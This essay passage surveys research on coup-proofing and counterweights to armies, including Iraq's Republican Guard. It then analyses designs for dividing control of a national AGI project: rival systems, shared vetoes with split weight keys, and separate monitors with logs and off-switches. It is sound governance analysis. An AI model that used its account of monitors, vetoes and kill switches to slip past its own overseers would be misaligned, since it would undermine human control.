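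A guard could also deter only the hasty plotters. The success rate would then rise to 80%, and the guard would look useless even though it had prevented a coup. Powell reduced this problem with a selection model, which estimates the chance of an attempt and the chance of success together, and so accounts for how plotters choose their moment. De Bruin's sixteen case studies trace how soldiers outside the plot resisted, which makes it less likely that her result comes only from a change in who attempts coups.

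### The year after a ruler creates a new force

Long-established counterweights to the army seem to affect it differently from new ones. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. She attributes this to resentment in the regular military, as in Nkrumah's Ghana. Creating a new AI agency might carry the same danger, if armies are a good guide.

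A ruler considering a counterweight has to weigh the extra coup attempts against the lower success rate. As an invented example, suppose a ruler without a counterweight faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed. The yearly risk of losing power to a coup is then 2%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 35% but raises the chance of an attempt to 6% in its first year, the risk that year is 2.1%. If the chance of an attempt then returns to 4%, the risk drops to 1.4% a year. Over ten years, the ruler has about a 14% chance of falling to a coup with the guard, compared with 18% without it.

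On these numbers, the guard is worth having for any ruler who expects to last at least two years, because the total risk by the end of the second year is about 3.5% with the guard and 4% without it. A larger jump in attempts or a smaller drop in the success rate would change this conclusion. De Bruin thinks risks of this kind help explain why counterbalancing is not more common.

The type of force may matter as well. VanMeter summarises what De Bruin found when she divided the data:

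| New force | Attempts in the following year |
|---|---|
| Popular militia | Significantly more |
| Intelligence service | Significantly more |
| Presidential guard | No significant change |
| Militarised police | No significant change |

De Bruin also compared four governments that set up counterweights in the 1960s and 1970s. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police forces without provoking a successful coup. Mali developed a popular militia and Ghana a presidential guard, and both governments fell to coups. One interpretation is that soldiers find a police force less threatening because its job is clearly different from the army's.

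However, there is little evidence that any type of force is safe. An insignificant result may mean only that there were too few cases to detect an effect. With only four countries, it is impossible to separate the effect of the type of force from other differences between them, such as Cuba's having just been through a revolution. Ghana also doesn't fit the pattern well, since guards in general show no significant link with new attempts, but the army there also had Nkrumah's planned militia to worry about.

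### Coups that turn into civil wars

De Bruin found that coup attempts are more likely to start a civil war where there is an armed counterweight, though the risk is not especially high overall. Guards who resist a coup do not always win quickly, and those who resist because they fear for their force have the same reason to keep fighting if the first day goes badly.

She gives the example of the Dominican Republic, where plotters overthrew the government without bloodshed in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 escalated into a civil war. A long fight may be better for a ruler than a quick defeat, but citizens may well prefer the bloodless coup. A study that records only whether the ruler survived will therefore miss part of the harm.

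Counterbalancing can also lead to civil war without a coup happening first. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, argues that rebels benefit when a ruler is reluctant to send the best-protected troops away from the capital. He expects this mainly when the ruler faces a serious threat of a coup, because a more secure ruler can risk sending those troops to the provinces. If so, the rulers with the most reason to counterbalance would also run the greatest risk of rebellion by doing so.

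### Do counterweights cause coups, or does fear of coups cause counterweights?

De Bruin argues that creating new counterweights provokes coup attempts. The main weakness in this finding is possible reverse causation, which, according to VanMeter, she openly says she has no evidence to rule out. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may set up a guard, and the plotters may then attempt the coup they were already planning. New guards and coup attempts would then be correlated even if the guards provoked no attempts.

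Reverse causation could also hide a benefit. Suppose secure rulers face a 2% chance of a coup attempt each year and have no counterweights. Insecure rulers face a 4% chance and set up counterweights, which cut it to 2%. A researcher who compares the groups will see 2% in both and may conclude that counterweights do nothing, although they halved the risk for insecure rulers. Researchers can correct for this statistically only if they measure the original danger well, and measures such as income and past coups miss much of what a ruler knows about particular officers.

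Purges raise the same difficulty. Rulers use them to remove disloyal people, and Jin counts them as a sign of strong coup-proofing. But in the regressions by Gassebner and his co-authors, purges robustly predicted more coup attempts. Purges may anger the officers who survive them, or rulers may purge when they have already discovered a threat, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

The direction of the error depends on when rulers counterbalance. Jin finds no consensus on this. Quinlivan, Belkin and Schofer, and several others suggest that rulers counterbalance when the risk of a coup is high. If so, the simple comparison makes counterbalancing look worse than it is.

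Jun Koga Sudduth argues the opposite. Taking power away from officers gives them a reason to attempt a coup, so a ruler does best to wait until they are too weak or disorganised to try. A good time is just after a coup that failed or brought the ruler to power, because officers then find it harder to coordinate another. On this view, rulers create many counterweights when the risk of a coup is low. The simple comparison would then make counterweights look more effective than they are, and a rise in attempts after a ruler creates a new force would be harder to attribute to danger that already existed.

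Recent research on autocracies supports part of Sudduth's argument. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2024), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2025, examines whether dictators counterbalance more after a failed coup. Kyzym used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that had a failed coup with the change in countries that did not, so lasting differences between the two groups cancel out. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing, and used Sierra Leone and Turkey to illustrate the process.

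Sierra Leone was also one of De Bruin's two successful cases. Its government may have avoided a successful backlash because it chose police, as her comparison suggests, or because it picked a good moment. Kyzym's finding also makes it less clear that new forces cause the rise in coup attempts after they are created. Coups tend to follow earlier coups, so if dictators often create new forces after a failed attempt, some of the attempts in the following year may have been going to happen anyway.

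Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster studied 145 states from 1976 to 2005 and found that governments tend to imitate the counterbalancing of countries with a similar history of coups. Sharing a non-democratic system did not have this effect. The researchers reason that rulers copy others because trial and error is too dangerous. They cite a count showing that, of the West African leaders who lost power between 1960 and 2004, 14 died violently, 17 went into exile and 21 were arrested.

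They also found that the structure of a state's forces changes slowly. If a country's effective number is one point above its usual level this year, their estimates imply that it will still be about 0.74 points above that level next year, other things being equal. Researchers who compare a country with itself over time therefore have few large changes to study.

Researchers might get around the problem of reverse causation by studying rulers who add a force because a similar country did so. These decisions depend less on the threat of a coup at home, so researchers could check whether coup attempts still rise afterwards. The test would be imperfect, because this influence is strongest between countries whose most recent coup attempts happened at about the same time, and their rulers may therefore face similar danger.

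## What counterbalancing does to armies at war

Most scholars of the subject think coup-proofing makes armies fight worse, because it suppresses skills that are useful both for winning battles and for overthrowing a government. For example, a commander who can move three brigades overnight without asking headquarters could also use them in a coup.

### Four practices that weaken an army

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge attributes the damage to four practices: how an army promotes officers, trains soldiers, arranges command and manages information. Her *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) describes what each practice looks like in an army built for war and in one built to prevent coups.

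An army built for war promotes officers who do well in battle or in exercises, and removes those who do badly. A ruler who fears a coup prefers instead to promote relatives, party members or people of the same sect. Talmadge argues that such rulers often hold back talented officers on purpose, because soldiers who admire a winning general might follow that general against the government.

Rulers who fear a coup also restrict training. Modern armies depend on combined arms, in which infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft support one another, and units can learn this only in large exercises. But an exercise gives officers an excuse to move armed units close to the capital, so these rulers limit live ammunition and the number of units that may train together. Quinlivan argued that such rulers encourage expertise because skilled officers understand how risky a coup is, but Talmadge thinks they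 usually fear expertise.

In battle, commanders on the spot need to react quickly, and soldiers need to know whose orders to follow. Rulers who coup-proof their armies control important units outside the normal chain of command, rotate officers often, and keep decisions in their own hands, so units wait for permission while the enemy moves.

Neighbouring units need to tell each other what they see, but officers who can share battlefield reports can also share plans for a coup. Rulers therefore limit contact between officers and spy on them. Officers who fear punishment also stop reporting bad news. This makes centralised command worse, because the one person who makes all the decisions is relying on false reports.

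Only part of this is counterbalancing, but rulers seldom use it alone. Talmadge argues that a guard or militia can rarely be sure of beating a competent professional army, so a ruler who fears a coup also makes the army less competent.

### Iraq's war with Iran, 1980 to 1986

Talmadge's best-known case is Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011) reconstructs from captured Iraqi documents, tapes of Saddam's meetings and interviews with former officers. Saddam had helped seize power by force in 1968 and expected others to try the same. One of his generals remembered him comparing the army to a pet tiger.

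Saddam Hussein's main counterweight was the Popular Army, a militia of the ruling Ba'th party. It grew from 100,000 members in 1979 to 250,000 in 1980, when the regular army had about 200,000 soldiers. The Popular Army and the Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the palace, both took orders from him outside the normal chain of command.

All four practices were in place when the war began. Saddam had promoted lieutenant colonels to major general and given them divisions, although they had never held the posts in between. Popular Army recruits got about two months of training, mostly with small arms. Few officers went abroad to train on Iraq's Soviet weapons, because Saddam worried that they would come home as communists. Baghdad made almost every battlefield decision, and political officers in the units reported to Saddam on their colleagues.

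Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980 with 2,750 tanks, against about 500 working Iranian ones, and in some places outnumbered the defenders six to one. It used these advantages poorly. The air force and the army fought almost separately, tank crews could not fire accurately on the move, and infantry did not scout ahead. Iraq took about four weeks to capture the city of Khorramshahr from 3,000 Iranian regular soldiers and several thousand Revolutionary Guards, who had little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. Iraq suffered 8,000 casualties and lost 100 armoured vehicles in the battle, and by December Saddam had given up attacking.

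Iraq's engineers and supply units did well, however, and got an armoured division across the Karun River in the dark. Talmadge suggests that Saddam tolerated these skills because people who build bridges threatened him less than people who manoeuvre tanks. If Iraqi culture or economic backwardness had caused the army's failures, the engineers should have struggled too.

Iran then drove the invaders out. Saddam had forbidden his troops to retreat, so near Dezful in March 1982 they held their positions while Iranian forces broke through and attacked their flanks. Iran took at least 15,000 prisoners. Iraqi commanders feared execution and hid their losses, so they did not get reinforcements. At Khorramshahr that spring, the Iranians aimed their mass infantry attacks particularly at the Popular Army, which Saddam had built to balance the regular army and which broke most easily.

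### What changed late in the war

After the defeats of 1982, Saddam reportedly had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance, and he began to promote others who had fought well. Larger changes came after Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf, in February 1986. In meetings that July and the following March, his generals persuaded him to build an attacking force out of the Republican Guard and to let it work differently.

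| Practice | Iraqi forces early in the war | Republican Guard after 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Party membership and family ties mattered most | Battlefield record mattered more, and Saddam removed incompetent relatives |
| Training | Short, with little practice in large operations | Day and night, with rehearsals on full-size copies of Iranian positions |
| Command | Baghdad approved most moves and rotated officers often | Field commanders ran operations, and the rotation stopped |
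| Information | Officers avoided talking to each other and hid losses | Reports reached commanders faster, and the services could communicate |

Iraq's Republican Guard grew from two brigades early in the Iran-Iraq War to more than two dozen by 1988. That April, Iraqi forces retook Faw in a quick battle. They won four more offensives between May and July, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

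Saddam achieved this while keeping the Guard, the regular army and the Popular Army under separate chains of command. If the Guard is counted with the army, the effective number was about 2.0 in 1980 and 1.9 in 1987, so the forces were almost as divided when they fought well as when they had fought badly. But he allowed more unity within the Guard than before, including a working general staff.

While Saddam Hussein was turning the Republican Guard into a fighting force, he set up a Special Republican Guard, staffed mainly with the original guardsmen, to defend him in Baghdad. After the war he dismissed many of the commanders who had won it. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) links Iraq's poor showing in the wars of 1991 and 2003 to a return to the old coup-proofing practices.

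Talmadge thinks Saddam relaxed his coup-proofing measures because he had come to see Iran as a greater danger than his own officers. He may have been right. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani 2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states, which close off many of the usual ways of plotting one.

Iraq's recovery has other possible explanations. Iraq had used chemical weapons since 1983, it imported almost four times as much weaponry as Iran by value, and Iran had lost huge numbers of soldiers in repeated mass attacks. These advantages do not easily explain why the Guard improved so much more than other Iraqi units. But Saddam also gave the Guard new equipment and the best officers from the rest of the army, so comparing it with those units probably exaggerates what the new practices achieved. The military analyst Kenneth Pollack also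 points out that the Guard's exercises and operations were heavily scripted. It may have learned a few attacks by heart without becoming flexible.

### Evidence from many wars

Counts of soldiers and weapons don't measure most of what counterbalancing does to an army. Powell (2017) notes that in January 2014 every quantitative measure of military strength would have put Iraq's army far ahead of Islamic State, yet Islamic State went on to rout it. So researchers have tried to measure how governments treat their armies.

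Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared the two sides in each battle. They expected coup-proofing to harm leadership, initiative and coordination between units, and argued that its effect depends on how much of it a country has relative to its opponent. Two heavily coup-proofed armies may be evenly matched, as Iran and Iraq were for years. Their data on battlefield outcomes supported the argument. However, they measured coup-proofing by the effective number of military organizations, so they could not tell whether division itself caused the harm or whether divided states also tended to promote the wrong people.

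In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (2018), Narang and Talmadge answered thirteen questions about each country that had fought an interstate war in the past century, such as whether an intelligence agency watched the army and whether soldiers had recently put down protests. They then tested which answers were associated with victory and defeat. Earlier studies had often judged relations between a government and its army by a single measure, whether there had been a recent coup. By that measure the United States and Iraq looked the same in 1991, even though Iraq had avoided a coup by purging its officers.

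States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win, even after accounting for type of government and material strength. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose, and armies that helped run the country were nearly as likely to lose as those. The presence of paramilitary forces had no significant effect on who won.

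Both studies compare countries that differ in many ways, and a government that excludes good officers may have other weaknesses that make it lose wars. *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* (Bausch 2018) addresses this problem with a laboratory experiment. Volunteers played in groups, each with a leader who had to choose a general to fight for the group. In some groups generals could try to overthrow the leader, in others the members held elections, and in others the leader was secure.

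Bausch's first model predicted that leaders who faced coups would pick loyal generals over able ones. The second predicted that they would rotate generals, because a general who keeps fighting gains experience and becomes more dangerous. Leaders in the groups where coups were possible did both more often than leaders in the other groups. Elected leaders made the best choice for the group about nine times in ten.

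The rules of the game made coup-proofing less attractive than it often is in reality. The groups fought a war in every round, so a bad general always hurt the group, and a leader who lost office in a coup kept the winnings from the war. Leaders still weakened their own side. The experiment shows that fear of a coup can cause loyalty-based appointments and rotation, though volunteers who could lose a few points were under much less pressure than a dictator who could be killed. The experiment did not test the effects of dividing an army into rival forces.

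A single score for a country's whole army may also hide differences between places. Government troops tend to fight less well the farther they are from the capital, and *Capital gains* (*Conflict Management and Peace Science*, May 2026) argues that this tendency changes as counterbalancing intensifies. If so, dividing the army could affect a battle in the capital's suburbs differently from one at the border.

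### Is division itself the problem?

Several findings suggest that a government could, at least in part, use rival forces for protection, in an army or in an AI project, without adopting the other coup-proofing practices. Iraq's Republican Guard improved while the country's forces stayed divided. Narang and Talmadge found a strong link between defeat and the exclusion of good officers, but no link between defeat and the use of paramilitaries.

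South Vietnam's leaders generally promoted officers for loyalty and kept tight control of command, and most of the army's units fought badly. The leaders relaxed these practices for the 1st Division, and Talmadge found that for most of the war it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. In 1975, when President Nguyen Van Thieu took over command decisions, even the 1st Division collapsed. Her theory explains the 18th Division less well. That division had an unremarkable record but held the town of Xuan Loc for eleven days that April against a whole North Vietnamese corps. Thieu did not interfere with its commander, but she could not establish whether the commander had earned the post on merit.

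*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) argues that the purpose of dividing security forces matters. Earlier research found that soldiers in divided forces were more likely to defect, leaving the state's forces to join an uprising. Dworschak attributes this to the frustration and weakness that coup-proofing causes. Under differentiation, where forces are divided by task, specialised training makes each force better at its job, and its soldiers are less likely to think they are on the losing side.

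India has many separate forces but little risk of a coup. It needs heavy units to deter Pakistan and lighter ones to fight insurgents. Tunisia under President Habib Bourguiba had a well-funded army whose three brigades could train together, and a separate interior ministry force to handle unrest. The army resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed.

Dworschak's statistical analysis found that differentiation made defection less likely. This evidence is helpful, but it concerns loyalty during uprisings, not performance in battle. Researchers also have to infer a government's purpose, largely from how likely a coup seems. Countries where coups are unlikely tend to have other advantages, which may explain some of the loyalty.

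Dividing the armed forces can also weaken them. Powell (2014) points out in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that rival forces take money and equipment from the regular army and make joint action harder. Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko had at least eight overlapping security organisations, and the services communicated so poorly that the air force once bombed its own soldiers by mistake.

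Iran's war with Iraq shows how much divided forces depend on cooperation. Iran fought with a regular army and the Revolutionary Guards, which the new regime had created partly because it distrusted the army. In September 1981, commanders from both managed to combine the two forces and broke the siege of Abadan. Several of those commanders then died in a plane crash. In the next large attack, near Bostan, the Guards charged without waiting for the army's artillery. Iran won but suffered heavy casualties.

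Rival forces can each fight well, and division weakens them mainly when they have to fight together. Joint training would help, but it would also let officers from different forces get to know each other, which rulers who fear coups try to prevent. How much protection these rulers would lose depends on why counterbalancing works. If De Bruin is right that resistance to a coup matters much more than obstacles to coordination among plotters, a ruler could allow a lot of contact between forces and keep most of the benefit. No study has tested this directly.

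The political scientist Dan Reiter also argues that some kinds of coup-proofing avoid the trade-off between safety and strength. Paying officers well is a likely example, since it makes them less willing to attempt a coup without making them less able to fight. Powell calls this the traditional view but doubts it holds everywhere. He expects dictatorships to spend most of the extra money on allowances that keep officers happy but add little to the army's strength. In a democracy, public scrutiny pushes more of it into defence.

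### Making up for a weak army

Rulers who have weakened their armies can look for security elsewhere. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) call this substitution in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*. Using worldwide data from 1970 to 2001, they found that coup-proofed states facing foreign threats were more likely to form alliances and to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These weapons can deter an enemy without a large, skilled army that might turn on the ruler. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran fits the pattern, since Saddam was afraid to expand his conventional forces.

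The finding on weapons depends on data that may be incomplete, because states hide these programmes, but Brown and his co-authors argue that missed programmes should make the link harder to find. With alliances, the cause could run the other way. Hillel Frisch had earlier suggested that rulers with a powerful foreign protector can risk dividing their armies.

If states often make up for armies weakened by coup-proofing with nuclear or chemical weapons, coup-proofing has harms that a study of battles will not reveal. A state may avoid defeat and look no worse off, while its neighbours face a new weapons programme.

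### The guardianship dilemma

All these choices stem from what scholars call the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove the ruler. Zerba adds that the more a dictator depends on soldiers to repress opponents, the more privileges the soldiers can demand and the less the dictator controls them.

In the standard version, the ruler sets the army's strength according to the danger from outside. Suppose a weak army loses half its wars and carries a 1% risk of a successful coup each year. A strong army loses only a tenth of its wars, but the coup risk is 5%. If the chance of an attack is 5% a year, the ruler's total risk is about 3.5% with the weak army and 5.5% with the strong one. If the chance of an attack is 20%, the totals are 11% and 7%. The ruler should therefore strengthen the army only when the yearly chance of an attack exceeds 10%.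 Saddam's change of policy in 1986 follows this logic.

Jack Paine, another political scientist, reformulated the dilemma by pointing out that soldiers can be disloyal in two ways, by staging a coup or by standing aside when an uprising threatens the ruler. A competent, professional army can often expect to survive under a new government, so it has less reason to fight for the old one than an army of the ruler's relatives and clients, who will probably lose everything if the ruler falls.

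This can reverse the result. Suppose the threat is now an uprising, and the strong army stands aside half the time. The ruler falls in all of those cases and in a tenth of the others, for a total of 55% of uprisings. The weak but dependent army always fights, and the ruler falls in 50% of uprisings. The weak army is then safer, however likely an uprising is. The strong army becomes worth having again only if its officers also expect to suffer under the rebels, because then they will fight.

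Paine's argument resembles De Bruin's explanation of why palace guards resist coups. It also suggests that some rulers have little reason to regret the damage coup-proofing does to their armies. But a ruler can weaken the army too much. In Mali in 2012, soldiers fighting a rebellion complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré was not giving them the means to win, allegedly because he wanted to stay in power. Their mutiny turned into a coup, and in the crisis that followed, the rebels took nearly half the country.

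## Three ways to divide control of an AGI system

A brigade commander controls most of what a coup requires, including soldiers, tanks and a base. A national AGI project has parts that different agencies could control separately, but it is not obvious how far a government should separate them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as an open research question whether an American national project should contain several distinct AI projects or be a single large one.

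### What a government could divide

A government could divide computing power, the model weights, decisions about training, testing, permission to deploy, and command of AI-run weapons.

Agencies can divide computing power by each owning a data centre, or by sharing one and each holding a switch that shuts it down. An agency with its own data centre can keep working after the others turn against it, while one with only a switch can stop the work but can't do any itself.

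The project can give each agency a full copy of the weights, or it can encrypt them and split the key among the agencies. The key can be split so that any two of three agencies can rebuild it together, while one agency alone learns nothing about it. In simplified form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each agency gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but a line through only one of those points could cross the axis at any height. Splitting the key works better for weights in storage than for weights in use. Ordinary chips cannot run encrypted weights, so the agency that operates the machines could keep a readable copy unless the hardware prevented it.

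Decisions about training include what data a system learns from and which rules it learns to follow. In its 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even once AI does most of the work. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file, right after training and storing that code in several safe places. If anyone later alters the weights, a new fingerprint won't match the stored one.

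One agency can build a system, another test it, and a third decide whether it goes into use. The third agency can also give partial permission. It might let researchers use a model but refuse to connect it to the internet. Command of AI-run weapons is the power most like command of ordinary armed forces, and a government can divide it among many officers or require several of them to approve each major order.

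### How an order passes through each design

Most ways of combining these parts resemble one of three designs. Suppose the head of an agency orders an AI system to search the army's networks for security flaws. The order could be legitimate, since engineers have to find flaws before they can fix them, or it could be preparation for a coup.

In a rival-systems design, several agencies each have their own capable AI system and can resist one another. One agency's system can start the search for flaws at once, because nobody outside the agency has to agree. If the other agencies notice and suspect a coup, they can use their own systems to fix the flaws, warn the army or disable the first agency's computers.

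In a shared-veto design, a single AI system carries out major orders only when several agencies approve. Each agency signs or refuses the order, and software or hardware around the system counts the signatures and blocks the order if there are too few. If the other agencies find a way around the count, an agency that refused has no AI system of its own to fight with.

In a separate-monitor design, one agency runs the AI system and an independent agency monitors its use. The system starts carrying out an order immediately, and the monitor receives a record of the order and of what the system does. The monitor can demand an explanation, alert a court or the legislature, or switch the system off. An order therefore goes ahead unless the monitor intervenes, whereas under a shared veto it cannot go ahead without approval.

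Only the rival-systems design is counterbalancing in the strict sense, because it alone lets one agency resist another with its own means. A veto is more like a rule that troops need a second signature to leave barracks, and a monitor is more like the political officers who reported to Saddam Hussein on their colleagues. Both are forms of coup-proofing, and a monitor with an off-switch has some power to resist, but we can't infer how well either would work from the evidence about palace guards.

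### Rival suppliers and separate commanders

Few published proposals would create true rivals. The closest is what Forethought calls a balance of production, in which the armed forces buy autonomous weapons from several providers. If one provider had secretly subverted its weapons, they would be too small a share of the arsenal to carry out a coup. But if all the providers used AI from the same project to design their weapons, that project could subvert all of the weapons. Forethought therefore wants different AI projects to supply the systems that design and pilot them. It also expects projects of similar ability to field systems that watch each other in high-stakes settings, which is impossible if one project is far ahead.

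Buying from several companies protects a government mainly from those companies. If one commander controls all the robots, no matter who made them, that commander still has no rival.

Forethought proposes spreading command as well. Lower-ranking officers would each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general could use a large force only by going through human subordinates. Officers who refused an illegal order would also have their own weapons to resist it. In a 2026 post on government AI, Forethought similarly suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person may command. It hopes Congress will put such rules into law, because the current ones are in a Pentagon directive that officials could withdraw at any time. Spreading command would give a robot army the protection that human armies already have, but it is not counterbalancing, because the officers would still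 belong to one chain of command.

### Votes, split keys and switches

Shared vetoes are more common in the proposals. As an alternative to scattered command, Forethought would let a large group of weapons act together, but only on orders approved by several senior people. Larger changes of objective could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also wants contracts that let both the government and the AI company veto especially dangerous projects or deployments.

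The most detailed plan for an American project comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Congress would give a board of technical experts, led by civilians, binding authority over the project's main technical decisions. A supermajority of the board would have to agree at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before pre-training, the first phase of training;
- after pre-training, before the further training that refines the model;
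- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. If they could not make the case, the project would have to wait.

Stopping a training run would need much less agreement than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by going to one designated colleague, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that somemight use this power for sabotage, but expects the damage to be limited because a pause of more than about an hour would need senior approval. The president could also order a halt alone.

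Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the appointment rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may have more than three seats. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, members of one party could not approve a new stage by themselves. The five members would still sit on one board rather than represent five independent agencies.

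Hastings-Woodhouse designed the board to prevent accidents and loss of control over AI, and left concentration of power outside the plan's scope. But the plan lists an "internal coup" among the crises to prepare for, with emergency shutdown or military intervention as possible responses. Military intervention requires an army that the plotters do not already control, so it relies on a rival force outside the project.

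Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a more elaborate shared veto, though its author calls it closer to work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Nine founding countries would share control: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over once AGI existed.

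The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting its basic rules, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or about 78%, and would meet the vote requirement alone, but it would still need five other founders to agree. The draft treaty in the appendix contains only the vote requirement, which would make the other founders' veto much weaker.

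A national project could use the same mechanisms with agencies in place of countries. But a foreign government can refuse an American president more easily than an American agency can.

### Logs, audits and alarms

Nearly all the plans include separate monitors. In its 2026 post, Forethought proposes that the government log all its use of AI, that the logs count as federal records, and that software flag suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. It argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than officials, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check.

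Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent parties if somebody asks for help with a coup. For autonomous weapons, it proposes a remote off-switch that works whether or not the neural network has learned to obey it. Hastings-Woodhouse would have one team audit the project's safety work and another estimate the risk at each checkpoint, so that the people who manage the risk do not also measure it.

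Off-switches can conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to cut the data centres off from outside networks, which would make a remote switch impossible. The president would have to shut the system down through the designated person inside the project, who would then be an obvious target for anyone planning a coup.

Forethought's list of features for a single central project combines vetoes and monitors:

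- partnerships with companies in preference to nationalisation, with several organisations selling access to the project's systems;
- oversight by several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied nations;
- formal rules that the AI must follow the law, must not serve the political interests of a person or party, and must be available to several parties;
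- checks and balances among the project's senior officials.

Nothing on this list would give an outside agency a frontier system that the project could not take away, though shared access comes closest. In the same paper, Forethought says trusted outsiders, such as auditors and legislators from several parties, should get the same access to strategic AI as the head of state. But if the AI runs on the project's computers, whoever controls them can cut the outsiders off.

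### The odds with a shared veto

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much these designs might help. Suppose there are three agencies, and a would-be usurper has a 10% chance of capturing each one, or gaining control of its decisions, at some point during the project. Each agency also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing any given lawful order or being unavailable. The calculation treats the agencies as independent, so it leaves out flaws they share.

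If all three agencies must approve an order, misuse requires capturing all three, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But a lawful order goes through only if all three are available and willing, so the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

If any two of the three are enough, the chance that at least two are captured is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same formula with 5% in place of 10% gives the chance that a lawful order fails, which is 0.7%.

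| Who must approve | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single agency | 10% | 5% |
| All three agencies | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three agencies to agree carries less risk of both misuse and blocked orders than relying on a single agency. Whether to require all three depends on how bad a coup is compared with a blocked order. Over 1,000 major orders, unanimity would block about 143 and the two-of-three rule about 7. Accepting those 135 or so extra failures would reduce the risk of misuse by 2.7 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a coup is at least 5,000 times as bad as the average blocked order. A coup may well be that much worse if most orders can wait a week, but probably isn't if some of them are urgent responses to an attack.

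This is a reason to use different rules for different decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as approving a new test, and supermajorities for decisions that may be irreversible. Emergency halts need a lower threshold. If any one agency can order a halt, a necessary halt fails only when all three agencies fail to order it, about once in 8,000 times. However, there is a 27.1% chance that a usurper captures at least one agency and can then stop the system at will.

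Requiring unanimity has the same weakness, since one captured agency can veto everything, including an order to use the AI against the coup. Under the two-of-three rule, a usurper would need to capture two agencies to block that order.

Adding approvers can also make each of them less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra security forces at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. In one of his models, a lone guard is 75% effective, but each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because guards leave the work to each other, so a force of six is useless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn replied that this result depends on assuming that each extra guard subtracts a fixed amount. If each one instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, a larger force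 does much better and its effectiveness never falls to zero. No public data existed to show which model was closer to the truth.

Officials who sign orders could shirk in the same way. Suppose each agency relied on the others to read the details, and its chance of approving a misuse rose from 10% to 30%. The unanimity rule would then let through 2.7% of misuses, still fewer than the 10% that one careful agency would approve. The two-of-three rule would let through 21.6%, more than twice as many as the careful agency.

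A separate monitor can prevent misuse as well as the two-of-three rule does if it is alert. Suppose the operator and the monitor each have a 10% chance of capture, and an honest monitor stops 80% of misuse in time. The risk of misuse is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 2.8%. If an honest monitor stops only half of misuse, the risk rises to 5.5%. Lawful orders would still fail at least 5% of the time, because no other agency could carry them out when the operator was unavailable.

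### When rival systems reduce the risk

When rival agencies each have their own AGI system, a usurper needs to capture only one, because each agency can use its system without anyone's approval. If each of three agencies has an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, compared with 10% for a sole holder. However, the remaining agencies can resist the usurper.

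Suppose a captured agency would succeed in seizing power with probability s if it alone held AGI, and with probability r if it faced rivals. The overall risk is 0.1 × s with a sole holder and about 0.271 × r with three rival agencies. Rivalry therefore reduces the risk only if r is less than about 37% of s. If s is 80%, for example, r must be below about 30%.

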